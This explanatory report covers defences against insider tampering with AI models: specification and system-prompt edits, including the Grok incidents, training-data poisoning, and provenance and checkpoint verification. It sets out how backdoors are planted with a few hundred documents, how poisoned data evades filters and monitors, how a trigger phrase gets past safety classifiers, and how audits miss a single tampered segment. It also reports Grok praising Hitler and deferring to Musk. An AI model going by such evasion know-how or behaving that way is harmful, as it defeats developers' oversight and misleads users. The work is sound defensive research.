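Some developers train their models using a document that describes how the models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. In one method, a grading model scores answers during post-training by how well they follow the document, so one new sentence can affect a huge number of grades. An insider might add an instruction to treat a certain official's critics as unreliable. Training would teach the model to do this, and deleting the sentence afterwards wouldn't undo that training.

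A developer can reduce this risk by allowing only a few people to edit the specification, requiring several people to approve each edit, and letting most of the staff read the document and its history. Limiting the number of editors leaves fewer accounts that an attacker could steal to change the specification. Requiring several approvers makes a conspiracy harder to organise, and is practical because a specification should change much less often than code. If most of the staff can read the document, somebody will probably notice a sentence that plainly favours one person or company.

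Having many people read the specification helps less if the insider hides the instruction. He could train the grading model to treat a harmless-looking phrase as a signal, then put that phrase in the specification, where colleagues would see nothing odd. He would need influence over both the grading model and the specification, so the developer should give those permissions to different people.

People outside the organisation can also read system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, under which signatories include the system prompt and a specification of intended behaviour in their report on a model.

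### The Grok incidents

Grok is a chatbot that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help, and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

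Babuschkin added that the system was working as it should. Users found the problem because xAI let them see the prompt. But by his account, one employee had changed a public chatbot's instructions without anyone's agreement, and nobody else saw the edit until it was live.

Grok's prompt was changed again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including some about baseball salaries, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

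xAI didn't say who had done it or how. The person might have used an administrator's exemption, edited the live service directly, or found some other route. In any case, xAI had a review process for prompts that at least one person could avoid.

xAI promised additional checks so that employees couldn't modify Grok's system prompt without review. It also promised to publish the system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change, and to set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers. The prompts were on GitHub by 19 May, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The checks could prevent another unauthorised edit, while publication and monitoring can only shorten the time a bad edit stays in service.

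The next incident came within two months. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into Grok, which restored a set of old instructions, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company noticed bad responses on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours. The round-the-clock team, if it was in place by then, did not stop the episode quickly.

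xAI blamed a faulty update this time and did not call the change unauthorised, so a second engineer may well have approved it. A reviewer could easily miss such a problem. The change was to code that helped determine what instructions Grok received, and the offensive wording might have been in a different file that nobody had touched. To catch it, the reviewer would need to see the complete text that the model receives, before and after the change.

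Publishing the prompts also failed as a safeguard. The software developer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the line about political correctness was missing from the entire history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public had been reviewing text that was not necessarily what Grok received. Willison recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. A developer's own reviewers also need to be sure that the prompt they review is the one in use, so the live service should load its prompt only from the protected branch.

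A week later, xAI changed Grok's prompt and published the edits, as it had promised. Grok 4, the newest model, had been searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. Because the edits were public, Willison (2025) could quote the new line, which instructed Grok to base responses on its "independent analysis".

The published collection was still incomplete. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website later exposed the prompts of several personas, including one with instructions to convince users of conspiracy theories. The Future of Life Institute's list of what xAI had published by November 2025 doesn't mention personas. Two-person review wouldn't necessarily have changed this prompt, because review helps an organisation keep to its own intentions, good or bad, and the prompt may have been just what the company wanted.

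Even so, xAI disclosed more than most developers. Of the other companies the institute examined, only Anthropic published its system prompts. It had published those for its website and mobile apps since August 2024, but without the descriptions of the model's tools. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems.

In August 2026, users made Grok repeat false accusations against Elon Musk, and a call to kill him, by putting the words in their own X profiles. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) reports that Grok's replies attributed this to prompt injection, in which a model treats text supplied as information as an instruction. No employee had to edit the system prompt. Reviewers can examine the code that passes profiles to the model and ask why the model needs them, but they can't approve what millions of users write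 in those profiles.

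## Approving training data that nobody can read in full

A second engineer can read every line of a code change before approving it. A change to the training data might add ten million documents, which would take a reviewer about 80 years of full-time work to read at a minute each. The reviewer could also read a harmful document and see nothing wrong with it. Two-person review therefore protects data much less than it protects code, unless the reviewer has something to check besides the text.

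### How few documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so the attacker has to plant more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

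A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to backdoor the models, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed.

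A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is about the simplest kind, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether theirs would survive post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, notes that earlier researchers had more trouble planting backdoors that insert flaws in code or bypass safeguards. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a more harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters when poison makes up 0.1% of the pre-training text. The effect also survived at far lower shares, but weakly.

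Anthropic argues that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an outsider's main difficulty was already getting chosen pages into a training set, not writing enough of them. An insider with permission to add data doesn't have that difficulty, and needing only 250 documents helps him because colleagues are less likely to notice so few.

### What a reader can find in a sample

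Suppose b of the N documents in a dataset are bad, and a reviewer reads n of them at random. The chance that the reviewer reads at least one bad document is approximately

1 − (1 − b/N)ⁿ

If a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 bad ones, a reviewer who reads 10,000 documents has a 0.25% chance of seeing a bad one. To have an even chance, the reviewer would have to read about 2.8 million, which would take 23 years. If the dataset has 100,000 documents and 250 are bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has a 92% chance of seeing a bad one.

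These figures hold only if the reader recognises every bad document they read. If the reader recognises only one in ten, the 92% falls to 22%.

A developer can often make an otherwise hopeless review easier by separating new documents from those already approved. If a data engineer adds 100,000 documents to a billion that colleagues have already approved, the reviewer should take the whole sample from the new ones. This works only if the engineer can prove which documents are new and that nobody has changed the rest.

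### What filters and monitors miss

Automated filters can scan all the data, but they have to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, are enough to backdoor a model. A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text lets through one part in a thousand, so an attacker has to submit a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. For a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is 0.00029% of the data. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which raises the figure to 0.00042%.

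The calculation assumes that the same small number of documents would work on a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, which nobody has shown. Two other assumptions favor the defender. The first is that the filter never discards good text, but a filter that wrongly removed 1% would deprive this model of a trillion tokens. The second is that the filter's misses are random, but an insider who can run the filter privately can test his documents and submit only those that pass, so he again needs only 250.

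A language model can also monitor training data by rating how concerning each example looks. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician when a user already held extreme views. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three different proportions, then had a monitor rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a scale of 1 to 5.

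| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, truly poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger point out that one correct flag is enough to start an investigation. The monitor did far better than their tests of the finished models, which seldom revealed the loyalty even when the tester knew which politician to ask about, and never otherwise.

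But the monitor gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in every sample. The samples were small, so as a rough guide, suppose it wrongly flags 2% of harmless examples and catches 40% of poisoned ones. In a set of 100,000 with 250 poisoned examples, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms and 100 true ones, and a small team could read all the flagged examples in a week. In a set of a billion with the same 250 poisoned examples, it would raise about 20 million false alarms and the same 100 true ones.

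Lamerton and Roger used openly alarming poisoned conversations, and they warn that subtler data might evade a monitor. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes such data. The examples looked like ordinary short answers, yet models trained on them came to favour a chosen person, country or religion. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped this, including a filter model given an exact description of how the attack worked and what it promoted. A human approver would presumably have done no better.

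However, unlike the attack Souly and colleagues described, this one depended on the poisoned share of the data, so a few hundred examples in a large set would have achieved little. It would suit someone who supplies much of a dataset, such as a contractor or the engineer who runs the model that writes synthetic examples. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on the data with records of its origin and tests of the trained model, which sometimes exposed the attack.

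### Controls that don't depend on reading

An approver who can't read the data can still check where it came from, who has changed it, and whether the training run used exactly the approved files. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note, includes tamper-proof tracking of all training data in its preferred plan. Its author suspected that leading developers were not yet doing this. A complete record still helps when filters fail, because investigators who notice odd model behaviour can search the saved data for the cause.

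The central control is a signed list of approved files. For each file, the list includes a hash, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing one letter produces a different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The digital signature shows that the approval system issued the list and that nobody has edited it since. A lab with a billion documents could pack them into 10,000 files and sign a single list of their hashes.

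Two people must agree to any change to the list of file hashes. The approver compares the new version with the old one and might see that 9,999 lines are the same and one is new. If an engineer reshuffles the whole dataset, every hash changes and the comparison no longer shows which data is new. The lab should therefore put new data in new files and let the training program do the shuffling.

The lab also needs a way to enforce the list. If the training code checks the hashes, a researcher who can change that code can remove the check. It is safer for the storage system to enforce the list, by letting a production run's service identity read only files on the current version. The lab can then tie the finished model to a particular version of the list.

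Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping datasets in write-once storage, where even an administrator can't alter a saved file, and recalculating the hashes periodically. Write-once storage preserves poisoned files as well as clean ones, so it protects data only after someone has approved it. A developer may have a legal duty to delete personal data, so it needs a deletion procedure, which should also require two people.

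Each item in the training data needs a recorded source. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the address and collection time of each web page, the model that wrote each synthetic text, and every filter and transformation the developer applies. With these records, a developer that discovers one poisoned page can find everything else from the same site. The collection program should write the record, because an insider who enters the source by hand can invent one.

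Different people should control the data and the filters, because an employee who controls both can plant documents and then adjust the filter to let them through. Banerjee and Aarne propose requiring several people to authorise any filter update. They would also divide the filtering stages among separate teams, so that no insider understands the whole system well enough to write documents that evade it. They concede that this slows the work, may make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. A filter is often a trained model itself, so its training data needs the same protection as the main dataset.

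A twelve-person lab can't staff several filtering teams, but it can move control of the filters from its three data engineers to two researchers who cannot add data and who review each other's changes.

Someone can also test the filters by planting known bad samples that the filters ought to catch. If a filter normally catches 99.9% of these, about one in a thousand should get through, and 50 in a thousand would mean that somebody had weakened the filter or that it had broken. This test reveals broad damage, but it will miss a change that makes the filter ignore only an insider's own documents, because none of the planted samples resemble them. Reviewing the filter's code is more likely to expose such an exception, at least if the exception is in the code and not in what a filter model has learned.

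### One change, from request to approved list

Suppose a data engineer at the lab wants to add 100,000 pages from medical websites. She files a request that lists the sites, the expected number of pages and the reason. A second data engineer approves the choice of sites before anyone collects the pages.

A collection program then downloads the pages under its own service identity. It records each page's address, time and hash, and saves the pages in write-once storage, where neither engineer can edit them.

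The filters run next, under an identity that the data engineers don't control. The evaluator has mixed in 200 planted samples, and only she has the list. The filters remove 199 of the planted samples and 9,000 of the pages, and log the reason for each removal. The evaluator's program removes the last planted sample so it doesn't reach the model.

The second engineer now has 91,000 pages to approve. He checks how many came from each site, compares the rejection rate with earlier batches, and reads 1,000 pages chosen at random. One small site has supplied 30,000 pages, far more than the request predicted. He asks why, and holds back the site's pages until he has a satisfactory answer.

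When he approves the rest, the system packs them into a new file, adds its hash to the list and signs the new version with a key that neither engineer holds. An infrastructure engineer who launches the next production run chooses a version of the list and can't use a folder of his own instead.

A dishonest data engineer could still defeat this process by proposing a medical site that she secretly controls. The source records would be accurate, the hashes would match, and the filters might find nothing. The second engineer's best chance of stopping her is at the start, when he decides whether to trust the site. He should choose some of the checks himself, such as looking up who owns the site and how long it has existed, rather than rely on the description in her request.

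### Post-training data

Insiders are the main risk to post-training data, but each dataset is small enough for two people to read a large part of it, and sometimes all of it.

**Human ratings.** Many developers pay people to choose the better of two answers, then train models on those choices. *GREAT* (2025), a paper on backdoors in this kind of training, cites earlier experiments in which poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough to steer a model. If 50 raters share the work equally, each supplies 2% of the data, which is within that range.

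A developer can limit how much of the training data any one rater contributes, and can enforce the limit without reading the ratings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggested such quotas for image and text classifiers in *Mithridates* (2023). They estimated how much poisoned data a training pipeline could tolerate by finding the smallest share that taught the model a deliberately easy backdoor. If a pipeline tolerates anything below 1% and each rater supplies at most 0.2%, at least five raters would have to collude to plant a backdoor.

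A percentage limit protects less well when the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. In a set of a million comparisons, 0.2% is 2,000 ratings. The developer can also give some comparisons to two raters without telling them which ones. This helps it spot a rater who repeatedly disagrees with colleagues about one subject, though it pays for those comparisons twice.

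**Reinforcement-learning environments.** In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards the attempts that score well. An environment consists of the tasks, the tools the model may use, and the program that scores its attempts. Some scoring programs check answers mechanically, for example by running tests on code that the model wrote. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) shows that even with such objective scores, a small amount of poisoned data can make a model answer harmful requests when a trigger is present.

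Colleagues can review the scoring program as code, and the lab can put the tasks on the signed list. Neither control would cover what an environment downloads while it runs, so the lab should package each environment with everything it needs, block downloads, and put the hash of the whole package on the signed list.

The lab can't list the model's own attempts for approval in advance, because they don't exist until the run begins. It can only approve what produces them (the starting checkpoint, the tasks and the scoring program) and save the attempts for later inspection. Forethought advises particular caution about reusing data that someone generates partway through training, because a person with access to the half-trained model might be able to craft harmless-looking examples that affect it in a hidden way. Forethought would admit such data only after tracking and vetting its origin.

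**Safety-classifier data.** An insider who backdoors a safety classifier, a model trained to block dangerous requests, can get past it with a secret phrase. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that about 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor, whether the training set held 8,000 examples or 33,000. They then tried the attack on data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers. With 32 poisoned examples, the phrase got 67 of 100 harmful requests past the classifier, and with 128 it got all 100 past.

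Developers judge these classifiers mainly by asking testers to break them, and testers have no obvious way to guess a secret phrase. Poisoning sometimes made the classifier easier to fool in other ways, but Bowers and colleagues found conditions in which this effect was small enough that testers would probably miss it. The study used fixed sets of attacks, so testers who adapted their attacks might have noticed more. The researchers say an insider might prefer poisoning the data partly because it may have no standard review process, and they advise developers to restrict access to it.

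The lab could also have a second person label every example. A random sample of 1,000 of the 33,000 examples has only about a 63% chance of including at least one of the 32 poisoned ones. At 20 seconds each, one person could label all 33,000 in under five weeks. The poisoned examples in this experiment were harmful requests labelled "harmless", and a second labeller who hadn't seen the original labels would probably disagree with many of them. Bowers and colleagues mention reviewing every example as a possible defence but didn't test it.

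The second labeller should not be able to add data to the main model's training set. The classifier is partly meant to block requests that the main model would wrongly answer, so one person who could poison both the classifier and the main model could remove both protections.

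## Tying the deployed model to the approved training run

The lab's staff now review the code, the settings and the data before a production run starts. Their approvals don't prevent a harmful change if someone can then run or serve something they didn't approve.

An insider could change the model without altering the files that reviewers approved in the repository. He could log in to a machine while a training job is running and change the program there, as former colleagues alleged one insider did at ByteDance. He could edit a stored checkpoint, so that the next job loads his weights and continues training from them. Or he could swap the model at deployment for one he trained elsewhere.

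Spradlin and colleagues therefore recommend that the production system check the software itself, as well as the identity of the person deploying it.

### How Google ties a running program to reviewed code

Google built a check of this kind, called Binary Authorization for Borg, for its own services. Borg starts and supervises programs, or "jobs", in Google's data centres. Google's description, last updated in May 2024, sets out four steps that software normally goes through.

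Each change first goes through two-person review. A build system then turns the source code into a program in a locked-down environment, separate from the staff who request builds. It signs a provenance record that lists the sources, the build settings and the hash of the finished program. The program goes into a container, a sealed package that engineers replace rather than edit. Finally, Borg runs the container under a service identity, and only the staff responsible for that service may start jobs under that identity.

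Borg runs this check when someone submits a job. The job needs a cryptographic certificate to prove its identity to other services, such as a database of user data. Before Borg's central controller issues the certificate, it checks the job against a policy written by the service's owners. By default, the policy requires that the program be traceable to readable source code, that the code come from a specified place in the repository, and that any settings have gone through the same review as code. If the job fails the check, Borg doesn't start it, even if the engineer who submitted it has permission to run the service. Changing the policy also requires review.

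Google described the system in its 2019 announcement as a move from trusting a job's identity to trusting specific, reviewed code. Trusting the identity had meant trusting every engineer who could use it. Now, someone who steals an operations engineer's account can start the approved program but can't give its permissions to their own program.

At least once a day, another process checks running jobs against the current policies. It may find a job that started before its owners tightened the policy, or one that someone started with the emergency override. It then notifies the owners, who have to deal with the job.

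Engineers can use the override during an outage, when waiting for review could do more harm than running unreviewed code. They must submit a justification. The system logs the job's details, including a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service identity.

Google says the purpose is to ensure that employees acting alone cannot directly or indirectly access or affect user data without proper authorisation and justification. So one employee, or a thief with one employee's account, normally can't run unreviewed code that has access to sensitive data. The override lets one person run such code by giving a reason, and colleagues find out afterwards. Spradlin and colleagues therefore want every override to trigger an alarm and a quick audit, and overrides to be rare enough that a malicious one stands out.

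Google runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on Borg, so the approach works at scale for ordinary software. This is weaker evidence that it would work for model training, because Google exempts iterative machine-learning development from review before deployment and uses other controls instead.

### SLSA's Build track and model signing

Google put the main ideas of its check into SLSA, whose Build track ranks provenance by how trustworthy it is. At Level 1, a build produces a provenance record, but it is easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build platform signs the record, which prevents tampering after the build. At Level 3, the platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from commands that users supply.

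A training job mostly runs commands that researchers supply, so a lab needs the Level 3 protections. If the job could read the signing key, a researcher could add a few lines of code to sign a false record. Spradlin and colleagues recommend that a trusted program set up each build, start it and sign the record when it finishes, while users' commands run in a separate environment without access to the key. The lab's launch system could do this for training jobs.

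A SLSA level covers a single build, not the components that went into it. A post-training run could have a flawless record and still start from a poisoned checkpoint. The lab also has to check the record of the run that produced that checkpoint, and of each earlier run back to the first.

The current version of SLSA, 1.2, has no Build Level 4. A future version might add one, under which each build would need a complete list of its inputs and anyone would have to be able to repeat it exactly. That would be difficult for training.

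Model signing applies the same kind of signature to weights, and OpenSSF released a tool for it in 2025. A signature on the weights alone doesn't show how the model was trained. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes also signing claims about the training, including the data, code and software environment, and binding them to the hash of the finished file. An approval gate would check these claims before letting the file into a trusted system. Tan and colleagues had not yet measured how well this design works or how much delay it adds. They observe that SLSA and similar software frameworks largely overlook where training data came from, and regard a framework that covers both software and training as an open problem.

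### What the record of a run must contain

A training run's provenance needs enough detail for a colleague to establish what ran and whether anyone approved it. It should include:

- **The code revision.** This identifies the exact version of the training program.
- **The hash of the data list.** The signed list of approved files then shows what the run was allowed to read.
- **The settings.** The record needs the final values, after any changes that an engineer typed at launch.
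- **The random seed.** This number determines the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.
- **The starting checkpoint.** Its hash links the run to the record of the run before it.
- **The environment.** This covers the container, the libraries, the drivers and the type of processor.

The software environment can affect a training run more than engineers might expect. For one reinforcement-learning system, vLLM's *Reproducibility* page tells users who want exactly repeatable training to remove an attention library and set three environment variables, one of which fixes how processors combine their results. If an engineer forgets one of these steps, two runs with the same code, data and seed can differ.

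Small research projects already keep such records. *AcroMELD* (2026), which describes a model for recovering fillable forms from PDF files, records each run's data index, starting checkpoint, final settings and code hash. Every checkpoint also stores those values, along with the state of the random-number generators, so that training can resume where it stopped.

Many teams use experiment-tracking software such as MLflow or Weights & Biases to collect similar information. In most setups the researcher's own program reports it, and a dishonest researcher could report something false. For a production run, the launch system should write the record itself. For the lab's latest post-training run, with the hashes shortened, it might look like this:

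| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Assistant 7, post-training |
| Code revision | 4be1…09, from the protected branch |
| Data list | version 31, hash a07c…5d |
| Settings | hash 6f22…b8, including harm weight λ = 1 |
| Random seed | 20417 |
| Starting checkpoint | Base 4, final step, hash 91d3…7e |
| Environment | container hash c5b8…14; 64 Nvidia H100 processors |
| Launched by | infrastructure engineer 2 |
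| Interruptions | hardware fault at step 3,120; resumed from step 3,000, hash matched |
| Logins | none |
| Final weights | hash e81a…c3 |
| Signature | launch system's key |

Spradlin and colleagues check such a record in three steps: they confirm that the signature is genuine, that the record belongs to the file, and that the record's contents satisfy the policy. Suppose an infrastructure engineer wants to release his own weights. If he attaches this record to them, the hash of the final weights won't match. If he writes a new record, he can't sign it. If he somehow gets the launch system to train on his own data, the signature and the hash will both be valid, but the policy check will fail because nobody approved the data list.

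### Who may launch, pause, resume or log in

An infrastructure engineer can safely launch a production run alone if the launch system accepts only merged code, reviewed settings and an approved data list, and the training machines refuse jobs from any other source. These checks must sit at what Spradlin and colleagues call a choke point, a place that every request has to pass through, because an attacker can avoid a check anywhere else.

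The engineer on duty should be able to pause a run without a second person's approval, since a quick pause can limit damage from a fault. A pause wastes expensive computing time but can't make the model harmful. The system should log each pause in case someone is pausing colleagues' jobs out of spite.

Resuming a stopped run needs more care, because the person resuming it could change what runs. Long runs stop often enough that a resumption attracts little notice. The launch system should treat each resumption as a new launch, using the same code and settings as before and accepting only the last checkpoint the job saved, after confirming its hash. A second person should approve any return to an earlier checkpoint or change to a setting.

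Nobody should be able to log in to the machines during a production run and alter the program in memory. Engineers can usually diagnose problems from logs and measurements the job sends out. If they must log in, two people should approve it, and the launch system should note the login in the run's record. The lab can then discard everything since the last checkpoint before the login and resume from that checkpoint on fresh machines. If the job saves a checkpoint every hour, the lab loses about an hour of training plus the length of the interruption.

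An emergency override is less dangerous in training than in Google's case, where an employee could misuse it to copy user data before anyone reads the alert. A model trained under an override can't harm users until somebody releases it, so colleagues have time to read the log and reject the model. The override is still useful to a saboteur, who can ruin the run without releasing anything.

### Checkpoints that run code when loaded

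Some checkpoint file formats can contain instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, long a common choice in machine learning, stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it, and those steps can call almost any function. Loading a pickle file can therefore run code that someone hid in it.

An insider could also use a checkpoint file to act with permissions he doesn't have. Suppose a researcher who can write to a folder of experimental checkpoints hides a program in one of them, and the program runs when the file is loaded. If an evaluator loads the checkpoint to test it, the program runs with the evaluation system's permissions and could alter the test results. If a production machine loads it, the program could access user data or replace the model in memory.

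The lab can prevent this by storing weights in a format that holds only numbers and a description of their layout, such as safetensors, and by having its loading programs reject any other format. Tan and colleagues propose that the gate enforce this rule. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a format that can run code. The gate scans the file, quarantines it and records what is missing, and the team has to repackage the model or obtain proof of its origin. A safe format doesn't rule out a backdoor in the weights, because such a backdoor consists only of numbers.

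### Why repeating the run does not settle the matter

An auditor can't usually check a provenance record by repeating the run and comparing hashes, because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, a common number format. Adding 0.000001 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the small number is lost in rounding, but subtracting 100 million from itself first and then adding 0.000001 gives 0.000001.

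A training program adds up numbers on many processors at once, in an order that can depend on which processor finishes first. The order slightly affects the result, and these differences grow as training continues. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even a correct computation may not match exactly when an auditor repeats it on other hardware, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone cheated. For the same reason, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) calls the record made during training the only authoritative account of a checkpoint's origin. If someone falsifies that record, nobody can recover the checkpoint's true origin by training again.

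There is also no fixed hash to compare the weights with during training. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights change at every step, so nobody can know in advance what they should be. Saving everything for later inspection would take a lot of storage. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so keeping a copy from each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes, before counting the other data an auditor would need.

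### Hashing every checkpoint

The launch system can hash each checkpoint as the job saves it, sign that hash together with the previous checkpoint's hash, and check the file against the signed hash whenever a program loads it. If someone edits a stored checkpoint, its hash will no longer match the signed one. Each hash takes up 32 bytes however large the model is, so 100,000 of them fit in about 3 megabytes.

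Hashing takes some computing time. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained on 48 processors. The team hashed the model's full state at every step, which took about six seconds each time, or a fifth of the running time. At the same speed, hashing only every hundredth step would have taken about 0.3% of the time. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the delay by computing the hashes on the graphics processors.

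The chain protects checkpoints in storage, but if someone tampers with a job while it runs, the job will save a harmful checkpoint and the launch system will hash and sign it as usual.

### Repeating part of the run

To detect tampering during training, an auditor can repeat short stretches of the run. If the auditor starts from a known checkpoint and trains for a few dozen steps on the same examples in the same order, the resulting weights should be very close to the recorded ones, because rounding differences have had little time to grow.

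Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, divide a run into segments of 50 steps. The trainer records hashes that commit him to the starting checkpoint, the examples and the final weights of each segment. The auditor then chooses k segments at random and repeats them. If a share s of the segments is fake, the auditor catches at least one with probability of at least

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a tenth of a training run is fake, checking 10 segments gives a 65% chance of catching it, and checking 29 gives a 95% chance. In the experiments, checking 10 segments missed 31% to 49% of runs that were one-tenth fake, 2% to 4% of runs that were three-tenths fake, and none that were half fake.

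An insider who wants to plant a backdoor might need to tamper with only one segment of the training run. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that their check, in which an auditor repeats some of the segments, would catch this in only 1.5% to 12% of cases. The chance is lower in longer runs. A run of 100,000 steps has 2,000 segments, so an auditor who repeats 29 of them has a 1.5% chance of including the altered one. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to repeat 95% of the run.

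The auditor also has to choose which segments to check after the trainer can no longer change the record. Otherwise, a trainer who learns that the checks are over can safely fake the rest. The record has to form a chain, in which each segment starts from the previous one's final weights and the last segment ends at the submitted model. Nguyen and colleagues' protocol doesn't yet require this, so a trainer could pass the check with segments from an honest run and submit a different model. They note that comparing the hashes would close this gap.

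Repeating 10 segments took under 1.5 seconds, but the models had at most 500,000 parameters. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, mainly because the auditor trained a separate reference model, partly to learn how much honest repetitions differ. That would be impractical for a frontier developer. It could instead estimate normal differences by repeating segments of the production run, but it would need to be sure those segments were honest.

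An earlier method, described in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), needs no tolerance. The trainer logs rounding decisions so that an auditor with different processors can reproduce the same weights, and the two then compare hashes of their checkpoints. The auditor has to repeat the training, and the largest language model tested was a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

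### Making training repeat exactly

Developers can also remove the randomness from training by fixing the order in which processors add numbers. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which gives the same result each time on the same machines, from reproducibility, which gives the same result on different hardware. Determinism is probably enough for a developer's own auditors, because they have access to the same kind of machines. They can repeat a segment of training and expect an exact match, so even a very small change would show.

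Determinism slows training because some processors have to wait for others. Qiang and colleagues report that it cut the speed of one compute-heavy part of training, the backward pass of a widely used attention program, by up to 37.9%. Their better scheduling made that part up to 1.28 times as fast as the earlier deterministic version. They say deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry. Developers also have reasons besides security to want it. For example, *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Michigan, describes comparing runs bit by bit to find bugs and hardware faults in production training.

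Full reproducibility costs much more. Anyone can repeat any training step of Gensyn's model, Open-1B, on an ordinary graphics card or a recent Apple computer and get exactly the published result. Training took 29.5 days and, according to Donaghy and colleagues, was about five times as expensive as it would have been with well-optimised standard software. Partly because of the expense, they trained the model on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scored lower on benchmarks.

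Even exact repetition gives certainty only about the steps that somebody repeats. Gensyn addresses this by publishing everything and letting many volunteers check different steps, but a company that keeps its data and weights secret can't do that. And if the approved data list included poisoned examples, an exact repetition will reproduce the backdoor.

A sensible compromise for most developers would be to hash every checkpoint in every production run, but limit deterministic training with large-scale repetition to post-training. Post-training runs are shorter, and Banerjee and Aarne think insiders are more likely to succeed at that stage. The developer could have someone who didn't work on a post-training run repeat all of it before release.

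### Checking the weights in service

Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so a fixed hash becomes useful again. Before a production machine answers any requests, a loading program should hash the weights and compare the result with the hash the lab approved for release. As with Borg, the machine should receive its certificate only if the hashes match. The system that distributes users' requests should send them only to machines with a certificate. Otherwise, an engineer could send some requests to his own machine without changing the approved ones.

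Developers often convert weights before serving them, for instance by storing each number less precisely to save memory. The converted file has a different hash, so the conversion needs a signed record that links the new hash to the approved one. The check must also cover any adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, because a harmful adapter can be loaded alongside a main file whose hash is correct.

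A check at loading can't detect a model swapped in afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the comparison periodically, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. If ordinary software on the machine reports the hash, an administrator could change that software to report the approved hash while the machine serves a different model. A security chip could instead measure what the machine loads and sign the result with a key that the administrator can't read.

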